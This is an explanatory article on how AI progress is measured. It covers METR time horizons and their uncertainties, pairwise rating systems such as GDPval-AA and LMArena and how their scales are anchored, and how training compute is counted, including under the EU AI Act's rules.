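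They also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong. The steady upward line can be read as steady growth in ability on a statistical scale, much like the ECI, but not as evidence that every doubling is the same gain in useful working time.

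Difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond the range of the old suite. Nguyen and Fithian point out that longer tasks could bring another flat stretch or an unusually steep one. In a flat stretch, horizons would grow unusually fast while ability grew at its usual pace. Checking for this requires results on individual tasks, because the horizons alone would make ability seem to be accelerating.

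### Errors in the human times

The human task times are rough. The March research note estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the tasks have expert estimates. This noise probably inflates the horizons of the best models, because the tasks that appear longest are likely to include many whose lengths METR has overestimated. One simulation suggested that removing the noise would lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% was plausible.

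Estimates of human working time also depend on judgment calls. Using the arithmetic mean of successful times instead of the geometric mean would raise average times by about 25%. METR also ignores failed human attempts. Kwa defends this by saying that contractors often failed for irrelevant reasons, but he concedes that counting a failure after X hours as evidence that the task takes longer than X hours would lengthen the estimated task times.

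In November 2026, ErnestScribbler recalculated the series with these uncertainties included (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

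If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the measured horizons are wrong but how fast they grow is not. Suppose the best horizon goes from 1 hour to 4 hours in a year, which is two doublings. If every human time is too short by a factor of 2.3, the true horizons are 2.3 and 9.2 hours, which is still two doublings. But if the times for short tasks are right and those for long tasks are double their true values, the true increase is from 1 hour to 2, which is one doubling a year, half the measured rate.

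The evidence is thinnest on this second kind of error. Most long tasks have no recorded human times, and Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the acceleration seen in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not test a related possibility, that METR assigned better contractors to the harder tasks. Kwa replies that the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows with length would barely affect the long-run trend. This is persuasive for the period since 2019, but less so for a doubling time based on a year or two of models, where the whole increase may be tenfold and an error of a factor of 2 is a large part of it.

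A stable doubling time also describes only the past. Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable growth curves to the version 1.1 data. The curves fitted about equally well and agreed about the past, but their forecasts diverged sharply.

### Tasks where human time predicts little

A time horizon is useful only if longer tasks are harder for AI. This holds for METR's software tasks, but only weakly or not at all for several other kinds of work.

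*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of the question. It tested 41 language models on specific examples of 6,648 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Workers with relevant experience reported how long each example would take a person and rated the responses from 1 to 9. The models scored 7 or more, meaning that a manager could use the response without edits, 60% of the time.

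Success rates fell only slowly as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, compared with 1.08 when the same researchers analyzed METR's data. A model that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on about 43% of ten-hour tasks at the first slope and about 25% at the second. The slope varied between occupations, and in about half of the 22 job families, including legal work and construction, length had no statistically significant effect. If the slope were exactly zero, a model would have no time horizon, because its success rate would be the same at every length and never cross 50%.

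A shallow slope also makes doubling times misleading. Suppose a new model raises the log-odds of success by 0.27 at every length, which takes a 50% success rate to about 57%. The horizon becomes 10 times as long on Mertens and colleagues' curve, which is more than three doublings, but only about 1.8 times as long on METR's, which is less than one. Mertens and colleagues find a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than METR's 3.6, yet the failure rate in their data halves only every 2.2 to 2.8 years. For this reason they prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. Doubling times from different sets of tasks are comparable only if the slopes are similar.

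It is unclear why the slopes differ so much. Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data and still found a steep slope of 0.99. Errors in the workers' reported times would flatten the curve, but they would explain the whole gap only if the typical error were a factor of 5.5. Subject matter alone doesn't explain it either, because the slope for computing and mathematical jobs was only 0.29. Mertens and colleagues think the nature of the tasks matters more, since METR's have fairly definite solutions and theirs are open-ended. The survey's design may also contribute. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. These conditions may remove much of the work that makes a job take a person 20 hours.

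METR has found similar limits in its own work, with little correlation between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding video. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Kwa would have expected price to be a decent stand-in for an engineer's hours, and says he does not know why the relation is missing.

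### Work that no program can check

METR's main series needs tasks that a program can grade. Developers need such tasks too, because they can use the automatic grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Kwa acknowledges that it is hard to write gradable tasks that do not overestimate performance on real work, since METR would have to make them more realistic than the ones AI companies train on. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in its own indexes in programming and mathematics, but it similarly cautions that the trend may not extend to work whose results are harder to verify. When METR's researchers judged agents' output as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, the agents scored substantially lower.

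METR's November 2026 update included some hard-to-score tasks, which have no pass mark that a program can apply and so do not fit naturally into a curve of success against time. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found models improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on verifiable ones.

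METR already separates the two kinds of work when it assesses individual models. In its summary of an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of the model's result on one optimization problem. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons at 80% success with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures on how their own staff use AI. The estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived these horizons from models' ECI scores, using the past relationship between the two indicators, rather than from direct METR measurements, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. Using the 80% level adds uncertainty,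 because small changes in a curve's slope move it much more than the 50% point. But the direction of the gap fits METR's own warnings, since real projects involve colleagues, existing code and unclear goals that METR's tasks leave out.

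## Ratings from head-to-head comparisons

Unlike METR's tasks, much office work has no pass mark that a program can apply, but a judge can usually tell which of two attempts at the same job is better. Rating systems turn many of these judgments into one number per AI model. The number has no maximum, so it cannot saturate as a percentage score can, but it only measures a model relative to the others in the comparison.

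### From wins to ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the best-known system, for chess players. It predicts the result of a match between A and B from the difference between their ratings, R:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A side that leads by 100 points has a 64% chance, and one that leads by 400 has a 91% chance.

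GDPval-AA applies the idea to office work. Artificial Analysis gives AI agents 220 tasks from an OpenAI dataset. AI judges then compare two models' files for the same task without knowing which model made which. In June 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1818, Claude Opus 4.8 had 1638 and GPT-5.5 had 1531. Fable 5's 180-point lead over Opus 4.8 implies that it should win 74% of their comparisons. Opus 4.8 should beat GPT-5.5 65% of the time, and Fable 5 should beat GPT-5.5 84% of the time, even if judges never compared those two directly.

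The formula can also convert a win rate into a rating difference. If a new model beats Fable 5 in 75% of comparisons, its rating is about 191 points higher (400 × log₁₀(0.75 / 0.25)). A later model can beat the new one by the same margin, so the scale has no upper limit.

Elo's method updates the ratings after every game, moving points from the loser to the winner. This suits chess players, whose strength changes over time. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve but finds the set of ratings that best fits all the results at once. The order of the results makes no difference, which suits AI models because they normally stay the same after release. Most AI leaderboards fit some version of Bradley–Terry but still call the ratings "Elo". Item response theory also uses this curve, with a test's difficulty in place of the opponent's rating.

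### Anchors and the dispute over chess ratings

The formula uses only differences between ratings, so, as with the ECI, someone must fix the scale by giving at least one competitor, the anchor, a chosen rating.

Without an anchor, ratings can drift, as they do in chess. Each game mostly moves points from one player to another, so the general level depends on who joins and leaves. If newcomers enter with low ratings and then improve, they take points from established players, whose ratings fall even though they play as well as before. If players lose points and then quit, those points stay with the remaining players, and everyone else's ratings drift up.

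Bobby Fischer's rating peaked at 2785 in 1972 and Magnus Carlsen's at 2882 in 2014. The 97-point difference predicts that Carlsen would score 64% against Fischer, but the two never played the same opponents at the same time. Chess players have argued for decades over whether higher ratings reflect better play or inflation. Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth used chess programs to judge the quality of the moves in old games, and found little or no inflation. In 2024 the international chess federation, FIDE, raised ratings below 2000 to correct for deflation, so a player rated 1000 moved up to 1400.

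Regan and Haworth could do this because chess players record their moves. AI evaluators can likewise keep the files or answers that old models produced, so that judges can compare them with new models' work after developers have withdrawn the old models.

### Opponents, judges and prompts

New opponents can systematically move existing models' ratings because models have particular strengths that one number can't fully describe. If one number were enough, new opponents would only make the ratings more precise. Suppose models A and B each win half of their comparisons with each other, and a third model, C, joins the pool. A beats C 75% of the time, but B beats C only 50% of the time. If judges compare each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit puts A about 60 points above B. It then predicts that A beats B 58% of the time, although A still wins only 50% of their comparisons.

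Ratings on GDPval-AA have usually drifted little. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting had 1777 points in April 2026 and 1769 in early June on the same scale. Newly added models' ratings can change more. *GDPval-AA v2*, an unsigned wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, lists Fable 5 at about 1756 in July, 62 points below its rating at launch a few weeks earlier.

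Changing the judges can also change the gaps between ratings. If the old judges prefer A's work to B's 65% of the time and sharper new ones prefer it 75% of the time, the gap grows from 108 points to 191, though neither model has changed. New judges may also care more about formatting or accuracy, which can reverse the order. Changing the prompts has the same effect, since a model that is strong at coding gains points when more of the prompts are about code.

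### How LMArena holds its scale

On LMArena, a public website once called Chatbot Arena and now called Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The rating code that the site's founders published in 2024 fixed Mixtral 8x7B's rating at 1114 and shifted all the others by the same amount. A newer version of the code, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, comes with an example that doesn't fix any model's rating. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest rating in that example, 1124, but this can't be compared with Mixtral's 1114.

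Some pairs of models meet more often than others on the site. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the fit reweights the votes so that these differences do not bias the scores. The reweighting does not correct for which models are in the pool or what visitors ask.

Arena moved from Elo updates to a Bradley–Terry fit in December 2023. It changed the fit in May 2026, when it added votes from ordinary chats with a single model. Since March, it had been turning 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these battles favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula. For example, if the left-hand position is worth 35 points, a model on that side will win 55% of its battles against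 an equal opponent, and the fit attributes the extra wins to the position instead of the model.

Neither term corrects for the change in prompts. The new battles include earlier conversation, longer and harder requests, and more coding. Arena also added votes from the preceding months and warned that scores might shift slightly. The ratings now describe preferences over a different mix of requests, so their definition has partly changed.

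Developers can also influence the ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which drew on data from 2 million battles, found that an undisclosed policy let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. The highest of many noisy ratings is usually too high. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that new votes would remove it. Eleven points correspond to a win rate of 51.6%, so luck alone probably raised ratings only slightly. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that the same companies had received a disproportionate share of the site's data. LMArena's argument about new votes does not address this, because a model trained to please Arena's voters would keep winning them. Arena still allows companies to test several versions, but marks a privately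 tested model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough votes after its release.

### Three re-anchorings of GDPval-AA

Artificial Analysis changed the anchor or the judges of GDPval-AA several times in 2026.

| 2026 | Scale | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| January | Original | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
| By June | Original | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| Mid-June | Human experts at 1000 | A panel of three leading models |
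| September 4 | Re-anchored for stability as new models join | A panel of three |
| Later in September | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash |

Only the first change of judge followed the withdrawal of an older model. In June Artificial Analysis replaced the single judge with a panel of three, and in September it updated the panel to newer models. The judges come from companies whose models they rate, and using three limits the effect on the ratings if one judge favors models from its own family.

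Adding a constant can in principle convert ratings from an old scale to a new one, because a new anchor shifts every rating by the same amount. Two models allow a rough check of this for the June change. Artificial Analysis had Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769 on the old scale, and their ratings fell by 252 and 238 points. The 14-point difference between these drops is smaller than the margin of error for each old rating, which systems-analysis.ru gives as 25 to 40 points. A shift of about 245 points therefore fits both models, even though Artificial Analysis changed the judges, the software and the number of steps allowed at the same time. But both models were near the top, so this check doesn't show whether the same shift works for weaker ones.

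The last September change, in which Artificial Analysis also began to fit the ratings with a model called Crowd-BT, is harder to undo. In its standard form, Crowd-BT assumes that judges sometimes pick the wrong side. If judges err 5% of the time, an observed win rate of 64% implies a gap of 112 points instead of 100, and a win rate of 90% implies 492 points instead of 382. Large gaps stretch more than small ones, so adding a constant to the old ratings can't convert them into the new ones.

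The anchor must also be one exact version of a model. In October, DeepSeek released an update of V4.1 Flash under almost the same name. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the update is rated 1746, 146 points above the anchor. If Artificial Analysis had pinned the update at 1600 by mistake, every other rating would have dropped by 146 points.

### Why Artificial Analysis froze the ratings

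While GDPval-AA was part of the company's composite index, drifting ratings would have changed the index scores of models that nobody had retested. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported in January that the company therefore froze each model's rating at the time of its evaluation. According to systems-analysis.ru, the second version of the test converted the frozen rating into a score between 0 and 1:

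score = (rating − 500) / 2000

Fable 5's rating of 1818 converts to a score of 0.659, and its later rating of 1756 would convert to 0.628. At the test's 20% weight in June, this drift would have lowered the model's index score by about 0.6 points.

Freezing keeps published scores stable but makes them depend on when a model was added. A model exactly as strong as Fable 5 but added in July would have entered at about 1756 and scored 0.6 points lower on the index. The formula also brings back the ceiling that ratings avoid, because any rating of 2500 or more counts as a perfect score. Artificial Analysis uses the same formula for AA-Briefcase, which remains in the index, and says it may change the limits as models improve. It has also had to update frozen values, for instance after fixing rare failures in the software the agents work in.

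### What the human anchor adds

Ratings are most informative about order and win rates among current systems, but even the order should be reported with a margin of error. In late November 2026, the top three models on GDPval-AA had ratings of 1866, 1857 and 1856, each uncertain by about 25 points, so their order was unsettled. Arena shows this uncertainty by listing the best and worst rank each model could plausibly hold.

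A rise in the top rating shows only that new models beat older ones, so it is weaker evidence about distance from any fixed standard. Human experts' work is a better reference point because it stays the same. On the scale introduced in June, a rating above 1000 meant that the judges preferred a model's work to the experts' more often than not. The size of the lead is much less certain. Fable 5's 818-point lead over the experts corresponds to a win rate of 99.1%, or about 2 losses if each of the 220 tasks were compared directly once. With 4 losses, the lead would be about 690 points. Artificial Analysis mostly compares models with similar ratings, so the estimated gap between the experts and the best models depends largely on a chain of comparisons through intermediate models, and on the assumption that the curve relating rating gaps to win rates holds along the whole chain.

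Older models allow a rough test of that assumption. If the June shift of 245 points applies across the scale, human experts would have scored about 1245 on the old scale. GPT-5 scored 1294 on that scale at its high setting and GPT-4o scored 348, according to systems-analysis.ru. The formula then predicts that GPT-5 wins 57% of its comparisons with experts and GPT-4o wins 0.6%. In OpenAI's study, in which human experts compared the files, GPT-5 matched or beat the experts on less than 48% of tasks and GPT-4o on about 12%. The predicted and observed rates differ moderately near the human level and by a factor of 20 far below it. Differences in graders and software may explain part of this, but the pattern is consistent with large gaps on the scale being unreliable.

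The human anchor also depends on the judges. The AI researcher Ethan Mollick objected to the June version because it relied on AI judges and because the origin of the human rating was unclear, according to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026). OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement among the experts themselves. Even so, a small consistent preference for AI-written work would shift the human rating relative to every model.

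Since September, the scale has been anchored to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and a rating of 1000 no longer represents human experts. The new anchor allows more precise comparisons of current models because the leading models beat it about 82% of the time, whereas they beat the human experts nearly always. But Artificial Analysis' description of the new scale gives no rating for human experts, so readers can no longer tell from a model's rating how it compares with them.

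## Counting training compute when training methods change

Benchmark scores, time horizons and ratings measure what AI systems can do, while training compute measures what developers put in. Deciding which operations belong to a model's training is difficult, and new training methods have made it harder. Training compute is therefore harder to compare over time than it looks, even though its unit, the floating-point operation (FLOP), is always a single addition or multiplication.

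### Two estimates of the same run

When developers do not publish the number of operations, analysts estimate it. One method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × training time

Chips often wait for data, so they run below their peak speed. Utilization is the share of peak speed they achieve, typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. OpenAI reported that training its image generator ImageGPT took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100 chips, which can do 125 trillion operations a second. At an assumed utilization of 30%, the training used 2,500 × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 trillion × 0.3, or about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

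The other method counts the calculations that the model requires. For a standard language model the rule is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, a model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The count is therefore 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, in line with Epoch AI's figure of 3 × 10²³. Some newer models activate only part of their parameters for each token, and for those models only the active parameters count.

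Where enough details are public, analysts can check the hardware method against an operation count. For AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP from the hardware method and 4.7 × 10¹⁷ from the operation count. For a 2016 project that searched for good network designs, the two results differed by about 40%. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually involves a guess about utilization.

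Neither method adjusts for numerical precision, although chips work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses peak speeds for Nvidia's H800 of 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1,513 trillion with 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit run can therefore have the same FLOP count as a 16-bit run and take about a third less chip time. Developers typically used 32-bit numbers until about 2019 and have since moved to shorter formats, so a FLOP in a recent model is often a less precise calculation than one in a model from 2015. If a developer does not state the format, the analyst has to guess. Epoch AI notes that for MedBERT, a small medical model, this uncertainty alone could change the estimate fourfold.

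### How the choice of models sets the slope

OpenAI's "AI and Compute" (May 2018) covered 15 systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, an increase of about 300,000 times from AlexNet to the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI deliberately picked well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time. A later addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012.

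Three years later Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and reached almost the opposite conclusion. GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which put the doubling time for 2018 to 2020 at more than two years.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, explained the conflict by dividing the history of 123 systems into three eras. From 1952 to 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. After 2010, it doubled about every 6 months. In late 2015, a separate group of very large models appeared, initially using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the others and doubling about every 10 months. Growth measured from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero therefore includes the jump between the groups, while growth measured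 from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 stays within the large group and is small.

The third era is the least secure. It contained only 16 models, which the researchers first picked by eye and then matched with a statistical cut-off. They said they were not confident in the distinction, and in 2024 Epoch AI replaced it with a simpler one, defining a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. With three times as many estimates as in 2022, Epoch AI calculated the growth rate in several ways. The last two columns of the table show its rates as doubling times and five-year totals.

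| Models and period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models, 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months | 1,200× |
| Frontier models, 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months | 4,200× |
| Frontier models since 2018, without two AlphaGo systems | 4.2× | 5.8 months | 1,300× |
| Frontier models since 2018, with them | 3.3× | 7.0 months | 390× |
| Notable language models, June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months | 77,000× |
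| Ten largest language models, since mid-2020 | 5.0× | 5.2 months | 3,100× |

The fastest rate comes from language models that started small and caught up with the rest of the field around 2020, so it is a poor guide to the growth of the largest models. The gap between 4.2× and 3.3× depends on only two systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. They used so much more compute than other systems of their time that including them makes later growth look slower. Epoch AI excluded them as untypical because they learned by reinforcement learning and used most of their compute to simulate games. That was reasonable in 2024, but it is harder to defend for later years, when language models also began to use a lot of compute to generate their own training material.

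Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×), doubling every 5.2 months. The rate has been stable, but the estimate depends on what developers disclose. A summary of Epoch AI's databases, including one launched in September 2026, still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 5× a year, the record would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2025. Either growth has slowed or developers have completed larger runs that outsiders cannot estimate, and the series alone can't show which.

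### Operations that the formula leaves out

The formula 6 × parameters × tokens suits pretraining, in which a model processes a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at problems, and the developer trains it on the results. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 1 trillion tokens of attempts, and its developer trains it on the best 10%. The formula gives 6 × 10²² FLOP for the tokens used in training. But writing all the attempts took another 2 × 10²³ FLOP, at 2 operations per parameter per token. The total is 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than four times the formula's result.

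Hardware estimates can instead be too high. Generating tokens keeps chips less busy than pretraining does, so Denain and Wu assume a much lower utilization for reinforcement learning. If an analyst assumes 40% utilization and the true figure is 10%, the estimate is four times too high.

For several years these errors hardly mattered. Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining a language model as for everything after it (post-training), according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In September 2024, reasoning models made post-training much more useful. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If pretraining stayed at 100 units and post-training started at 1, the total would rise only from 101 to 110 in the first four months, while the method was changing,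 and then to 200 in the next four.

Synthetic data and distillation raise a different problem, because the computation that improves one model may take place in another. Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to reproduce the behavior of a larger "parent". Epoch AI asks whether the student's compute count should include the parent's training, but gives no answer. If the count excludes it, a capable student may have a very small total. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) makes the same point in general terms, saying that distillation separates what a deployed model can do from the size of the original training run.

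Training compute does not include the compute a model uses to reason before it answers. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning may outperform one that writes 200, even if both used the same training compute.

### Why GPT-5 ranks below GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search, but Epoch AI concluded that it had very likely used less training compute. Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. On that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

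Epoch AI explains the reversal with a rough calculation. Suppose a developer spends 200 million dollars on pretraining and 2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, the developer could get equal performance by spending 20 million on pretraining and the same 2 million on post-training. Total spending would fall from 202 million to 22 million dollars, and training compute would fall by a similar factor. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is approximate because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

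OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the spare compute for experiments and enough high-quality training problems, and that competition pushed it to release a smaller model sooner. Epoch AI inferred this from outside, because OpenAI published neither model's training compute, but the account is plausible and fits a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold every year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than smaller competitors.

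A series of the largest training runs was therefore no longer a series of the best models. Which of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 used more compute also depends on what is counted. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

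### The European Union's counting rules

A regulator that uses compute as a legal test has to put its counting rules in writing. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can be classified as having systemic risk, which brings extra obligations. The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count it. Their general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and an annex covers particular cases.

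| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merged or started from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade answers in reinforcement learning | No |
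| Evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Failed experiments, and research whose only result is what staff learn | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Whether synthetic data are public or private can decide a model's legal status. Suppose a parent model with 1 trillion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and a developer trains a student model with 100 billion parameters on them. Generating the data takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training the student takes 6 × 10²⁴. If the data stay private, both count, and the student's total of 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the threshold. If the developer publishes the data, only the student's training counts, and the total is below the threshold. The parent's own training, perhaps 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, counts in neither case. The Commission makes an exception for public synthetic data because a developer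 may be unable to tell them from other public data.

Training compute counts exclude experiments, which cost more than anything else they leave out. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their spending when they listed on the stock exchange, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The estimates are uncertain and cover only three companies. The shares would be higher if measured in operations instead of dollars, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

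The European Commission lets developers use either the hardware formula or the operation count, as long as the result is accurate to within 30%. All operations count equally, regardless of numerical precision. The annex applies both methods to unnamed models. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP at 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilization. The choice of method can matter near the threshold. Computation repeated to save memory does not count, but it still takes chip time, so a developer who uses the hardware formula has to exclude it by lowering the utilization figure.

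The rules give every developer in the EU the same definition, which academic trackers cannot do, but the threshold is still not comparable over time. GPT-3 used about a thirtieth of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2020, and Grok 4 used about 50 times 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025. As Epoch AI points out, regulators who use a fixed threshold must either cover a quickly growing number of models or keep raising it. The Commission says its list of exclusions may change as the technology evolves. A revised list would create a break in the series, because a model above the threshold under one version could be below it under the next.

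### Models without published figures

Developers can follow the Commission's rules because they know how they trained their models, but outsiders often lack this information. Epoch AI found 33 models that had probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, and could not rule out another 22. It had high-precision estimates for only nine of the 33, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It gave no number for eight others, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

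When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI may estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that corresponds to the model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, leaving each out of the fit in turn, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

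Estimating training compute from benchmark scores fails when training methods change, because it assumes that a given score always takes about the same compute. A model trained with better algorithms scores higher for the same compute, so the method overestimates how much compute it used. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The method would probably have given a higher figure for GPT-5, which Epoch AI believes took less compute than GPT-4.5. For this reason, Epoch AI does not apply it to reasoning models. Epoch AI also tells researchers to exclude all such estimates when they study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

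Cost statements also give imprecise estimates of training compute. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In *Please Report Your Compute*, Epoch AI asked researchers to publish their compute routinely. The data that Denain and Wu used suggest that financial regulators may obtain more information than such requests do, because public companies must disclose their costs.

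### Counting chips instead of training runs

Several newer indicators measure the total compute of a company or of the world, because financial filings and power figures describe whole companies. In 2018 OpenAI considered a related measure, the capacity of the largest data center, and rejected it. It argued that compute per model was more likely to track a model's capability, because technical limits kept a single training run from using all the available chips. That argument is weaker now that much of the work takes place outside the final training run.

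In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimated the compute that five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers. It measured this in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's capacity as a multiple of one Nvidia H100. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million, with a wider interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million because Google does not say how it divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses. OpenAI's electrical power grew almost tenfold in two years, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, while its computing capacity grew about 17-fold because newer chips do more with the same electricity.

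World totals don't require dividing chips between companies, but their growth rate depends on what is measured. The total stock of AI computing capacity has grown by about 3.3× a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. The capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5× a year since 2024, after rising about sixfold in 2023. The two rates also cover different periods. Neither can replace training compute because, as Epoch AI notes, the leading developers don't use much of the world's stock.

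A company's total compute has a drawback as a measure of progress, because it rises when the company gains customers, even if its models stay the same. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving users in 2025, whereas research had taken a larger share in 2024. Spending has the same problem and also depends on prices. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, so if Anthropic's costs fell at that rate, its compute grew about sixfold a year. The H100-equivalent can also change meaning, because it compares chips by arithmetic speed, and capacity for running agents has recently grown much faster.

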